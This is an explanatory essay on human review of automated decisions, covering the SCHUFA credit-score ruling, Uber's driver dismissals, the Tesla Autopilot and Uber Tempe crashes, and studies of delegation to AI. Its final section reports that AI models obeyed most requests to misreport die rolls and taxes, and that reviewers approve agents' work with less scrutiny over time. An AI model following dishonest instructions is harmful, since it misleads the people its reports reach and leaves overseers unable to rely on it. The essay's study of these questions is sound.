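OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden after the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. The court doubted SCHUFA's argument because, in practice, the score normally determined whether a bank would deal with someone and on what terms. It asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023), how to interpret Article 22.

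The CJEU broke Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the third condition, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays such a determining role.

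So the judges asked whether the score was solely automated, and did not need to ask whether the refusal was. A bank employee may have read the application and typed the refusal letter, but the automated decision had already happened at SCHUFA.

Much of the judgment's force comes from how little OQ could have learned if only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision. SCHUFA would have made no automated decision, and so would not have owed her an account of the logic behind one. The bank might have owed her that account but generally could not have given it, because a bank receives the score without being told how it was calculated. Like the subagent that chose the café's letter from a handoff note, the bank had a result without the reasons for it.

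This is a good argument about whom the law should protect, but a less convincing account of who decided. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. The same score could then be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that follows it, but only information when the bank treats it as one factor among many. SCHUFA's legal position would depend on how banks behave, which it doesn't control. That is strange if a decision is something one party does at one moment, but less so under the scheme of Marx and colleagues. In their scheme, one loop's decision can trigger another, so SCHUFA and the bank may each have decided something.

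After the ruling, scoring that lenders rely on this heavily is unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German statute that might provide an exception, because it regulates the use of scores but not their production. The statute would also matter to a café in Germany because it allows a score to reflect an unpaid debt only in listed circumstances. The circumstance that covers ordinary reminders requires two written notices and a debtor who has not contested the claim, and the café had contested it.

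### Two employees in Kraków

Uber's fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to look for suspicious activity. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case, two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. Four drivers received messages saying that Uber had closed their accounts for fraud and would not reopen them. They went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber's Dutch company has its seat.

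The drivers lost at first. As the Dutch law firm De Clercq reports, the district court accepted Uber's explanation that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal and that two employees had to agree before closing an account. The court called this "meaningful human intervention".

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the same procedure and reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023). The judges' reasons mostly concerned missing evidence. Uber said its team in Kraków investigated every case by hand. But WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, notes that Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and then based its decision on the conversation.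 Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no sign that anyone had given these three drivers a chance to respond.

Uber had interviewed the other driver before closing the account. The appeal judges found it plausible that a person had really intervened, and the driver lost.

The ruling therefore leaves open what the two employees did. They may have studied every file. But Uber held the records and drivers could not see them, so it seems fair that the missing proof counted against Uber. An interview is also better evidence than a second signature, because a driver can supply facts that the software lacked. A reviewer who sees only the software's data has little basis for disagreeing with it. Still, a reviewer can interview a driver without intending to change the result.

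| Function | The loan | The driver's account |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A consumer applies to a bank | A driver's activity matches a fraud rule |
| Decision | SCHUFA's score, according to the CJEU | Uber's software, according to the appeal court (for three drivers) |
| Execution | The bank refuses the loan | Uber closes the account and ends the contract |
| Control | Bank staff could lend anyway, but rarely do | Two employees review the case, with no proof that they could change much |

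Locating the decision earlier had different consequences in the two cases. For the loan, it moved the decision from one company to another. Uber owned both the software and the review, so it had to answer for the dismissals either way, and the dispute was over whether they were lawful and what the drivers could find out about them. Neither court treated software as a party that could answer for anything. (Product liability, which raises the separate question of whether the software was defective, played no part.)

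The drivers and Uber were soon in another dispute, over what Uber had to disclose. The appeal court had ordered Uber to reveal the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, but Uber sent further information about the human review and nothing useful about the profiling. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, the district court held in October 2023 that this did not comply, because Uber had left out the automated part. Once a court has decided that the software's output was the decision, describing what people did afterwards does not explain that decision. The penalty accrued at €4,000 a day.

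The driver whom Uber had interviewed got no such explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the appeal court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. In many cases a person formally decides but an algorithm plays a crucial part in the result, and the people affected want reasons too. The Austrian data protection authority had granted a request of this kind in 2020 without finding that the decision was fully automated. The SCHUFA judgment, eight months after the Amsterdam one, covers some of these cases, because an output that people follow closely can itself count as a decision. It helps less when a reviewer briefly weighed the case and then decided as the software recommended.

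### What an override rate can show

The two rulings suggest asking whether the person acting on the software's output could depart from it, and whether that person ever did. On the first point, EU guidelines cited by Metikoš require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The test should probably also require that the reviewer have access to independent information.

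The obvious measure of what reviewers did is the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that they reject. The phrase "in almost all cases" describes a low override rate. Neither court set a minimum rate, and a small example shows why one would be hard to defend.

Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with scores so low that the software recommends refusal. Call a recommendation wrong if a careful person with the whole file would have granted the loan. Bank A buys an accurate score, and its reviewer reads every file. Bank B buys an inaccurate one, and its reviewer reads one file in ten and confirms the other recommendations without reading the files. Neither reviewer overturns a correct recommendation.

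| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches | 100% | 10% |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 0 | 180 |

The override rate here is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Both banks have a rate of 2 per cent, but Bank A's software errs in 2 per cent of cases and its reviewer catches every error, while Bank B's software errs in 20 per cent and its reviewer catches a tenth of the errors. Neither factor can be worked out from the override rate alone. With few cases, even a rate of zero is weak evidence about how the reviewer works. If each file has a 2 per cent chance of an override, fifty files will contain none about 36 per cent of the time, at either bank.

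Requiring reviewers to overturn a minimum share of refusals would make matters worse. A reviewer at Bank A who had to overturn 2 per cent could pick twenty files at random. The overturn rate would look the same as before, but on average fewer than one of the twenty refusals would have been wrong, and the bank would make about nineteen loans it should have refused.

Other evidence does distinguish the banks. If a second team re-examined 100 confirmed refusals from each bank's reviewer, it would find no mistakes at Bank A and about 18 at Bank B. An auditor could also insert files with known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Another test would be to attach good scores to files that plainly deserve refusal. Bank A's reviewer would still refuse them, while Bank B's would approve about nine in ten. Experiments on people who approve an AI system's work use similar methods. These methods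 are harder to apply to credit than to fraud, because a bank never learns whether someone it turned away would have repaid.

The example also exposes a weak point in the SCHUFA reasoning, because a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a lender relies on the score. Both banks refuse 98 per cent of applicants with low scores, which is surely "almost all cases", but Bank A's reviewer would have refused most of them without seeing the score. Only Bank B "draws strongly" on it, in the CJEU's phrase. The Court did not have to infer reliance from the refusals alone, however, because the Wiesbaden court had included strong reliance in its question. That inference is also reasonable for most real lenders, who lack the agency's data and so couldn't form an independent view. It would be less safe for someone with good evidence from elsewhere, such as an employee who has just interviewed a driver.

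The Amsterdam court's approach therefore seems the better guide. It looked at who the reviewers were, what they did and whether the driver had a say. A company can document these facts case by case, and a court can examine them without knowing how accurate the software is.

### Fines, new claims and a directive

The Dutch data protection authority has since applied Article 22 to Uber on a much larger scale. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000 after a complaint in France on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or removed them for low ratings. Uber contests this and plans to appeal. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*,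 the company says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation.

Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the suspensions remain a problem for it. A driver can't earn through the app while suspended, and the regulator treated each suspension as a decision, regardless of what a person might later do with the account. Like the CJEU, the regulator refused to treat an early automated step as mere preparation when that step had already caused the harm.

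In a document on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets it. No person reviews these decisions, and no company could have two employees consider every ride. If the claim succeeds, Uber will need one of the exceptions, perhaps that its contracts with drivers make automation necessary. It may also be harder to show that a decision affects a driver significantly, since low pay for one ride is a small matter, though it becomes a serious one over a year.

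Companies can't settle the question by pointing to the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of some systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that a firm can meet those duties and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the duties concern how firms design and set up a system, not how they reach a particular decision. For example, a firm could train its staff to distrust the software but give them only thirty seconds to review each file.

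Britain's new data law, by contrast, permits most solely automated decisions by default, including most consumer credit predictions, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains. The law defines such decisions as those with "no meaningful human involvement". The person affected still has rights to information, to human intervention and to contest the result. Critics say the law encourages token human involvement, because a firm that adds a reviewer may avoid having to provide even these rights.

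The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers work done through apps. It creates a presumption that workers are employees where the platform directs and controls them. It also regulates algorithmic management, the use of software to assign work or make decisions about workers. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) says that the directive "bans firing by algorithm" and requires platforms to explain how their systems monitor and evaluate people. Workers also gain access to human review of significant decisions, so a driver should no longer have to prove that a dismissal was solely automated before asking for a review. But if a national law doesn't specify what reviewers must know, do and record, a platform could satisfy it with the same two signatures that failed in Amsterdam.

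Most of those national laws don't exist yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 2026). The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (444, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, 2026, a Hungarian news report). In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The European Commission can now start proceedings that may end in fines. The GDPR, unlike a directive, applies without national laws, so a driver in Germany who loses an account can still rely on Article 22. The driver may still have to argue about whether the people who reviewed the case did more than confirm the decision.

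## How a jury divided fault between a driver and the maker of Autopilot

Someone who supervises a car that steers itself may have only a few seconds to notice a mistake, while Uber's reviewers in Kraków had time to open a driver's file. In Florida in 2019, a Tesla running its Autopilot software killed a woman at the roadside, and a jury later assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat but not the company.

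### The last 66 seconds on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton to Key Largo. The car's Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class this as a Level 2 system, meaning it helps with steering and speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. McGee was on the phone with American Airlines, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

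Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida listed the undisputed facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On a road like this one, the cruise control would go no faster than 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62, which overrode that limit but left the car steering itself.

| Time before impact | The driver | The car |
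|---|---|---|
| 66 seconds | Has a foot on the accelerator | Displays a message that cruise control will not brake |
| 20 seconds | Has a hand on the wheel from here on, according to Tesla | Keeps steering |
| 11 seconds | Would have a clear view of the junction | Keeps steering |
| Last few seconds | Drops the phone and reaches down for it | Detects a stop sign, the road's edge, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but sounds no alarm and does not brake |
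| 1.65 seconds | Has not braked | Autopilot shuts off with a visual alert and records no cause |

McGee admitted that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car covered in 11 seconds. With 1.65 seconds left, it had about 150 feet to go. It ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides died and Angulo was severely injured. McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and looked down.

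The two sides disagreed about how much of the system was still working. Tesla said McGee had taken control of the car's speed and disabled its automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot stays on when the pedal is a fifth of the way down, and that McGee never pressed it further.

### What McGee believed about the car

In its electronic manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads. McGee had not read the manual, and the car let him use Autosteer on a two-lane country road anyway. Each time he turned it on, the screen displayed a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom considered this an instruction, not an adequate warning, because it didn't mention the risk of injury or death.

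McGee knew that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for stop signs, and that he was responsible for it. But he also testified that he considered Autopilot a copilot that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. These beliefs are compatible. In Bloom's comparison, a ship's captain is responsible for the voyage but can still expect the first mate to handle the ship.

It is less clear where McGee got this idea. In 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the car's radar would detect anything large or dense and start braking. He said this probably worked better with Autopilot on. There is no evidence that McGee heard this. McGee thought he had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

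He also had three months' experience with the car. If a driver ignored repeated alerts, the software disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in those three months, including one on the night of the crash. He often got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. When he hit the Tahoe, he was one chime away from another strikeout.

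### Each side's case

Angulo and the estate of Benavides alleged that Autopilot's design was defective because it worked on roads it wasn't meant for, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and neither braked nor sounded an alarm for obstacles the car had detected. They argued that a designer should expect carelessness like McGee's, and cited the federal road-safety regulator's later finding that Autopilot combined weak checks on attention with a high degree of control over the car. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, thought the remedy in Tesla's later recall would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot on the day of the crash.

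In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. Tesla said no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it, because emergency braking was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and the Tahoe was off the road and side-on. McGee's car had detected the Tahoe only in a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. Tesla argued that a car that braked for everything outside its lane would also brake for hazards that weren't there. Over 70 models offered driver assistance at the time, and only one, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, restricted it to particular roads. The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed even without Autopilot.

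This is a good answer on braking but a less convincing one on strikeouts, because a longer suspension needed no new sensor. The software already counted McGee's strikeouts, and Tesla only had to stop him from cancelling each one by parking for a moment. Tesla objects that McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so its monitoring system had nothing to correct. If anything, that supports the plaintiffs' complaint, since a hand on the wheel is poor evidence that the driver is looking at the road.

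Florida law required the plaintiffs to show that a defect was a substantial cause of the injuries, but not that it was the only or main cause. The jury could therefore accept most of what Tesla said about McGee and still hold the company liable.

### From $129 million to $243 million

In its verdict on 1 August 2025, the jury put the harm at $129 million, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Of this, $70 million was for Angulo, which leaves $59 million for Benavides's death. Tesla owes 33 per cent of each amount.

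| | Jury's award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Compensatory damages | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | | $242.57 million |

McGee's 67 per cent comes to $86.43 million, but he does not have to pay it because he was not a defendant. Benavides's side had sued him separately and settled for an undisclosed sum.

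The percentages divide fault rather than measure how much of the harm each party caused. They also don't apply to the $200 million in punitive damages, which punishes Tesla for its own conduct and makes up over four-fifths of what the company owes. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) quotes the jury's instructions, which defined gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounts to conscious disregard for, or indifference to, other people's lives and safety.

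Tesla's liability also depended on who was suing. In most states, a driver who bears most of the fault collects nothing (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Under such a rule, if McGee had been injured and sued, and the jury had divided fault the same way, Tesla would have owed him nothing.

### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

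Part of the appeal concerns Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times compensatory damages. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, which would put the punitive award well within the cap. Tesla wants the court to calculate the cap from only its own share of the compensatory damages, which would lower the cap to $127.7 million and Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. The attorneys general of the three states want the same, and their July 2026 brief is the subject of Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

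Tesla mainly wants the court to throw out the whole verdict, including the finding that the company was liable. Failing that, it wants to pay no punitive damages. To support the second request, it has cited a state appeals ruling that barred punitive damages over the death of a Model 3 driver because his widow had not shown that Tesla probably knew its software would cause death or serious injury (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). Business groups support Tesla on liability too. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that manufacturers will leave out new safety features if including one exposes them to claims that they should have added others.

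In September, the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee had a false impression of how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, while the appeal was still pending, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was again blaming the driver's recklessness and not any defect.

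Like the drivers in Amsterdam, the plaintiffs depended on records the company held. Tesla told them that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher later recovered it. Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for what she called "willful" violations, Electrek reports. Tesla had earlier said that its delay in producing the evidence was a mistake, not deliberate, according to Fortune (2025).

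### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the car and take over if necessary, was in the driver's seat.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its reconstruction of the crash in 2019. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait one second before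 responding to an emergency, so that it would not react to false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

Vasquez had been looking down while a television programme streamed on a phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. A few months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars. Whenever Uber's software was driving, the company also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's maker, had installed.

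The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

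| Function | Key Largo | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | McGee turns on Autopilot for the drive home | Uber sends the car out on a test route |
| Decision | McGee sets the speed and Autosteer selects the path | Uber's software selects both |
| Execution | McGee's foot and Tesla's software drive the car together | Uber's software drives the car |
| Control | McGee can brake, and Tesla's lockout lasts only until he parks | Vasquez can brake, with Volvo's emergency braking off |

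### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can shield the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what it did. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on operator error. A control-room light had led the operators to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

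The Tempe crash seems to fit this description well. Uber decided how the software would treat pedestrians, how long it would wait before braking, and how many people would sit in the car, but only Vasquez, who decided none of these things, faced criminal charges. Vasquez's job was to watch a machine that usually needs no help, which people do badly. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) describes the problem as automation complacency, in which bored supervisors come to trust the system too much.

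But Uber was paying Vasquez to watch the road, and someone doing that would probably have seen Herzberg in time. So prosecutors may have been right to charge Vasquez, even if they were wrong to leave Uber out. Elish's idea is most useful here as a criticism of the decision to blame only Vasquez.

The Tesla verdict refutes a strong version of Elish's claim, on which the law can't hold anyone but the operator liable. The jury held the manufacturer liable, and all the money due under the judgment comes from Tesla. But Elish describes a tendency, and it took unusual circumstances to overcome it. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders with no part in the driving. Their case also reached a jury, whereas many similar cases had ended in dismissal or settlement. This one nearly did too. Fortune reports that Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

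The verdict is also hard to use either way because a moral crumple zone exists only where a person's share of the blame exceeds their share of control, and McGee had a good deal of control. He chose the speed, his foot was on the pedal, and he had only to look up. On the view that a machine acts under human supervision, he was an actual supervisor who neglected the job. His 67 per cent share of the blame may have been fair, in which case he wasn't absorbing anyone else's.

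The two outcomes are also not directly comparable. The Arizona prosecutors considered whether someone had committed a crime, while the Florida jury considered whether a product was defective and who should pay. A company can avoid a homicide charge and still lose a product liability case. Because Uber settled with Herzberg's family, no jury ever assigned it a percentage of the fault.

### Meaningful human control

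Elish's argument gives us reason to be suspicious when blame falls on an operator, but it doesn't establish how much control the operator must have for the blame to be fair. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control but not on what that meant. They argue that such control requires more than having someone present who can press a button, and they set two conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing.

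The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A person in the road is a reason to stop, and a car under meaningful human control would stop. The condition is about how the system would behave in a range of circumstances, so it can be met even when no one is steering.

Uber's car fails this test. Herzberg's presence was a conclusive reason to brake, but the software repeatedly misclassified her for over four seconds. McGee's car also seems to fail, since it detected the Tahoe and a pedestrian and drove on. Tesla can reply that the car was responding to a human reason, because McGee was pressing the accelerator. The engineers also had a moral reason not to let the car brake for objects outside its lane, since an unnecessary sudden stop can injure people in the car behind.

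That reply exposes the main objection to the tracking condition, that nearly everything depends on which reasons count as relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that McGee's wish not to kill anyone outranked his wish to get home quickly. That is surely right about this crash, but a designer must choose a rule for millions of journeys, and a rule that would have saved Benavides might kill someone else. A driver's input can also be much harder to discount than McGee's. After a Tesla left the road in 2026 and killed Martha Avila inside her house, a Tesla executive said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. If so, it is harder to say which human reason the car should have followed.

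The tracing condition requires that we can trace what a system does to at least one person who helped design it or uses it. That person must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. McGee met only the second requirement, because he accepted that he was responsible but was wrong about what the car would do when it came to a parked vehicle. People at Tesla understood this limit better, since the company's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles. If the crash traces to anyone who understood the system, it traces at least partly to them, which is consistent with the jury's decision to assign Tesla part of the fault.

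The condition gives a less comfortable answer for Tempe. Uber's engineers knew about the one-second delay and relied on the operator to compensate for it. But Vasquez also knew that the car was experimental and that watching it was the job, so we can arguably trace the death to Vasquez and stop there. The main objection to the condition is that one such person is enough to satisfy it. A company could train an operator thoroughly, obtain a signature, and leave the operator alone for hours with a task that people do badly. Elish would call that person a moral crumple zone. To rule this out, the condition would have to require that the person who understands the system also has a realistic chance of changing what it does. Vasquez had at most 5.6 seconds to do that, while the engineers who chose the delay had the chance for as long as the car was in development.

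## Experiments on people who delegate to AI and approve its work

Vasquez had a few seconds to correct Uber's software. Someone who delegates office work to an AI system usually has more time, both to instruct it and to approve its work. Experiments and usage records from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people are less honest when they give some kinds of instructions than if they did the work themselves, and that they miss a lot when they approve the AI's work.

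### Ten rolls of a die

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied the instructions with a game that behavioural scientists have used in hundreds of experiments. A participant watches ten rolls of a die and reports each result, earning the reported number in cents. Nothing stops the participant from reporting a higher number than the one rolled. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

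In the first study, 597 people in the United States either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who delegated gave instructions in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant chose | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | A report for each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | The number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Examples | One of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from (honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes) | About 50% |
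| Broad goal | A notch on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, had the same four groups, but those offered a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half used the machine, and their honesty was much the same as in the first study.

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". A participant using the dial only had to turn it towards profit. Each notch stood for a total between 35 and 60, and a simple script altered rolls at random until the ten reports added up to that total. The participant therefore got several false reports without writing any of them or choosing which rolls to falsify. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating easier because people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and a vague goal lets them avoid stating the lie.

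The finance manager's instruction to settle the invoices by Friday was also a broad goal, though an innocent one. A less scrupulous manager could set a target for cash collected without mentioning threats, and be pleased if the AI used them to meet it.

### Not knowing, or not saying

The dial's design may explain part of the fall in honesty. Only one of its seven notches counted as honest, so someone who picked a notch at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. But people did not pick at random when Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues reran the dial with 788 people in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. With the original labels, 31 per cent chose the notch for maximum profit and only 11 per cent chose the notch for accuracy.

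Engelmann and colleagues also tested why the dial has this effect. Some participants could preview what the machine would report at each notch. They tried seven or eight settings on average, compared with about three for the others, but cheated just as much. Changing the dial's labels had a much larger effect. When the ends read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the share of participants who were fully honest rose from 11 to 30 per cent, and the share who cheated as much as possible fell from 31 to 20 per cent.

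These results count against the idea that people cheat by giving the machine a vague goal because they don't know what it will do. Whether they have to call it cheating seems to matter more. Even so, 70 per cent moved the dial away from honesty when the other end was labelled "cheating", compared with about a quarter who wrote dishonest rules in the original study, so the labels probably don't explain everything. The study by Engelmann and colleagues shares an institute and two authors with the *Nature* paper, so it is not an independent replication.

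The dial is also an unusual way to give instructions, since most users of AI agents write them in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people did the same. By their own account of what they intended, about 25 per cent of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Participants asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people to. In a version about tax, they wanted a machine to declare 83 per cent of their income on average, slightly less than the 85 per cent they wanted a person to declare.

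### Delegates who refuse

The larger difference was between human and AI delegates. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them for matching what the principal wanted, so refusing to lie cost them money. They repeated the test with the tax task, in which a 35 per cent tax on declared income went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human delegates complied with about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible. Four AI models complied with about 95 per cent of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in the tax task.

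The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released by the end of 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would obey today. Warnings could also reduce the rates, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instruction. With a general reminder about fairness and integrity, the three newer models still cheated most of the time. The results on human principals should go out of date more slowly, because the rules, examples and dial all controlled simple scripts whose behaviour doesn't depend on how good AI models are. It's unclear whether those results hold when more than 25 cents is at stake.

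A dishonest manager used to need clerks to cooperate with an order, for example by typing a letter. If the pattern does carry over to firms, replacing those clerks with subagents removes people who might have refused.

### What users of coding agents approve

The best records of how people approve AI work come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. For a long time, it asked permission before each action by default. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like a low override rate, that figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they are willing to refuse, and that they mostly do so before the work starts.

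Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 coding sessions and finds that people make around 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

| Function | The dial | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A participant confirms a setting | A user sends a prompt |
| Decision | The participant picks a total, and the script picks which rolls to falsify | The user makes most of the plan, and the agent selects most of the steps |
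| Execution | The script reports ten numbers | The agent edits files and runs commands |
| Control | None before the reports go in | The user approves each command or leaves that to an automated check |

Concentrating on the plan is sensible if the steps are routine, but a plan that the user was right to approve can still lead to a command that deletes a database.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40 per cent. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when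 something goes wrong.

That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting (32 per cent of cases) was to correct Claude or supply missing technical context. But 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without reading any code. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have been more trusting from the start.

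Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, avoid this last problem by comparing reviewers with their earlier selves. They followed 400 people who reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) written by AI agents in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Approvals of human-written changes to the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient.

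Comments on the code fell too, by 22 per cent between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. Yu and colleagues consider this a sign of habituation, meaning that people look less closely after a run of good experiences. The evidence for this seems weaker than they suggest, because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. They concede that they had no direct measure of the code's quality and that the agents received updates during the year.

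### A dangerous command among routine ones

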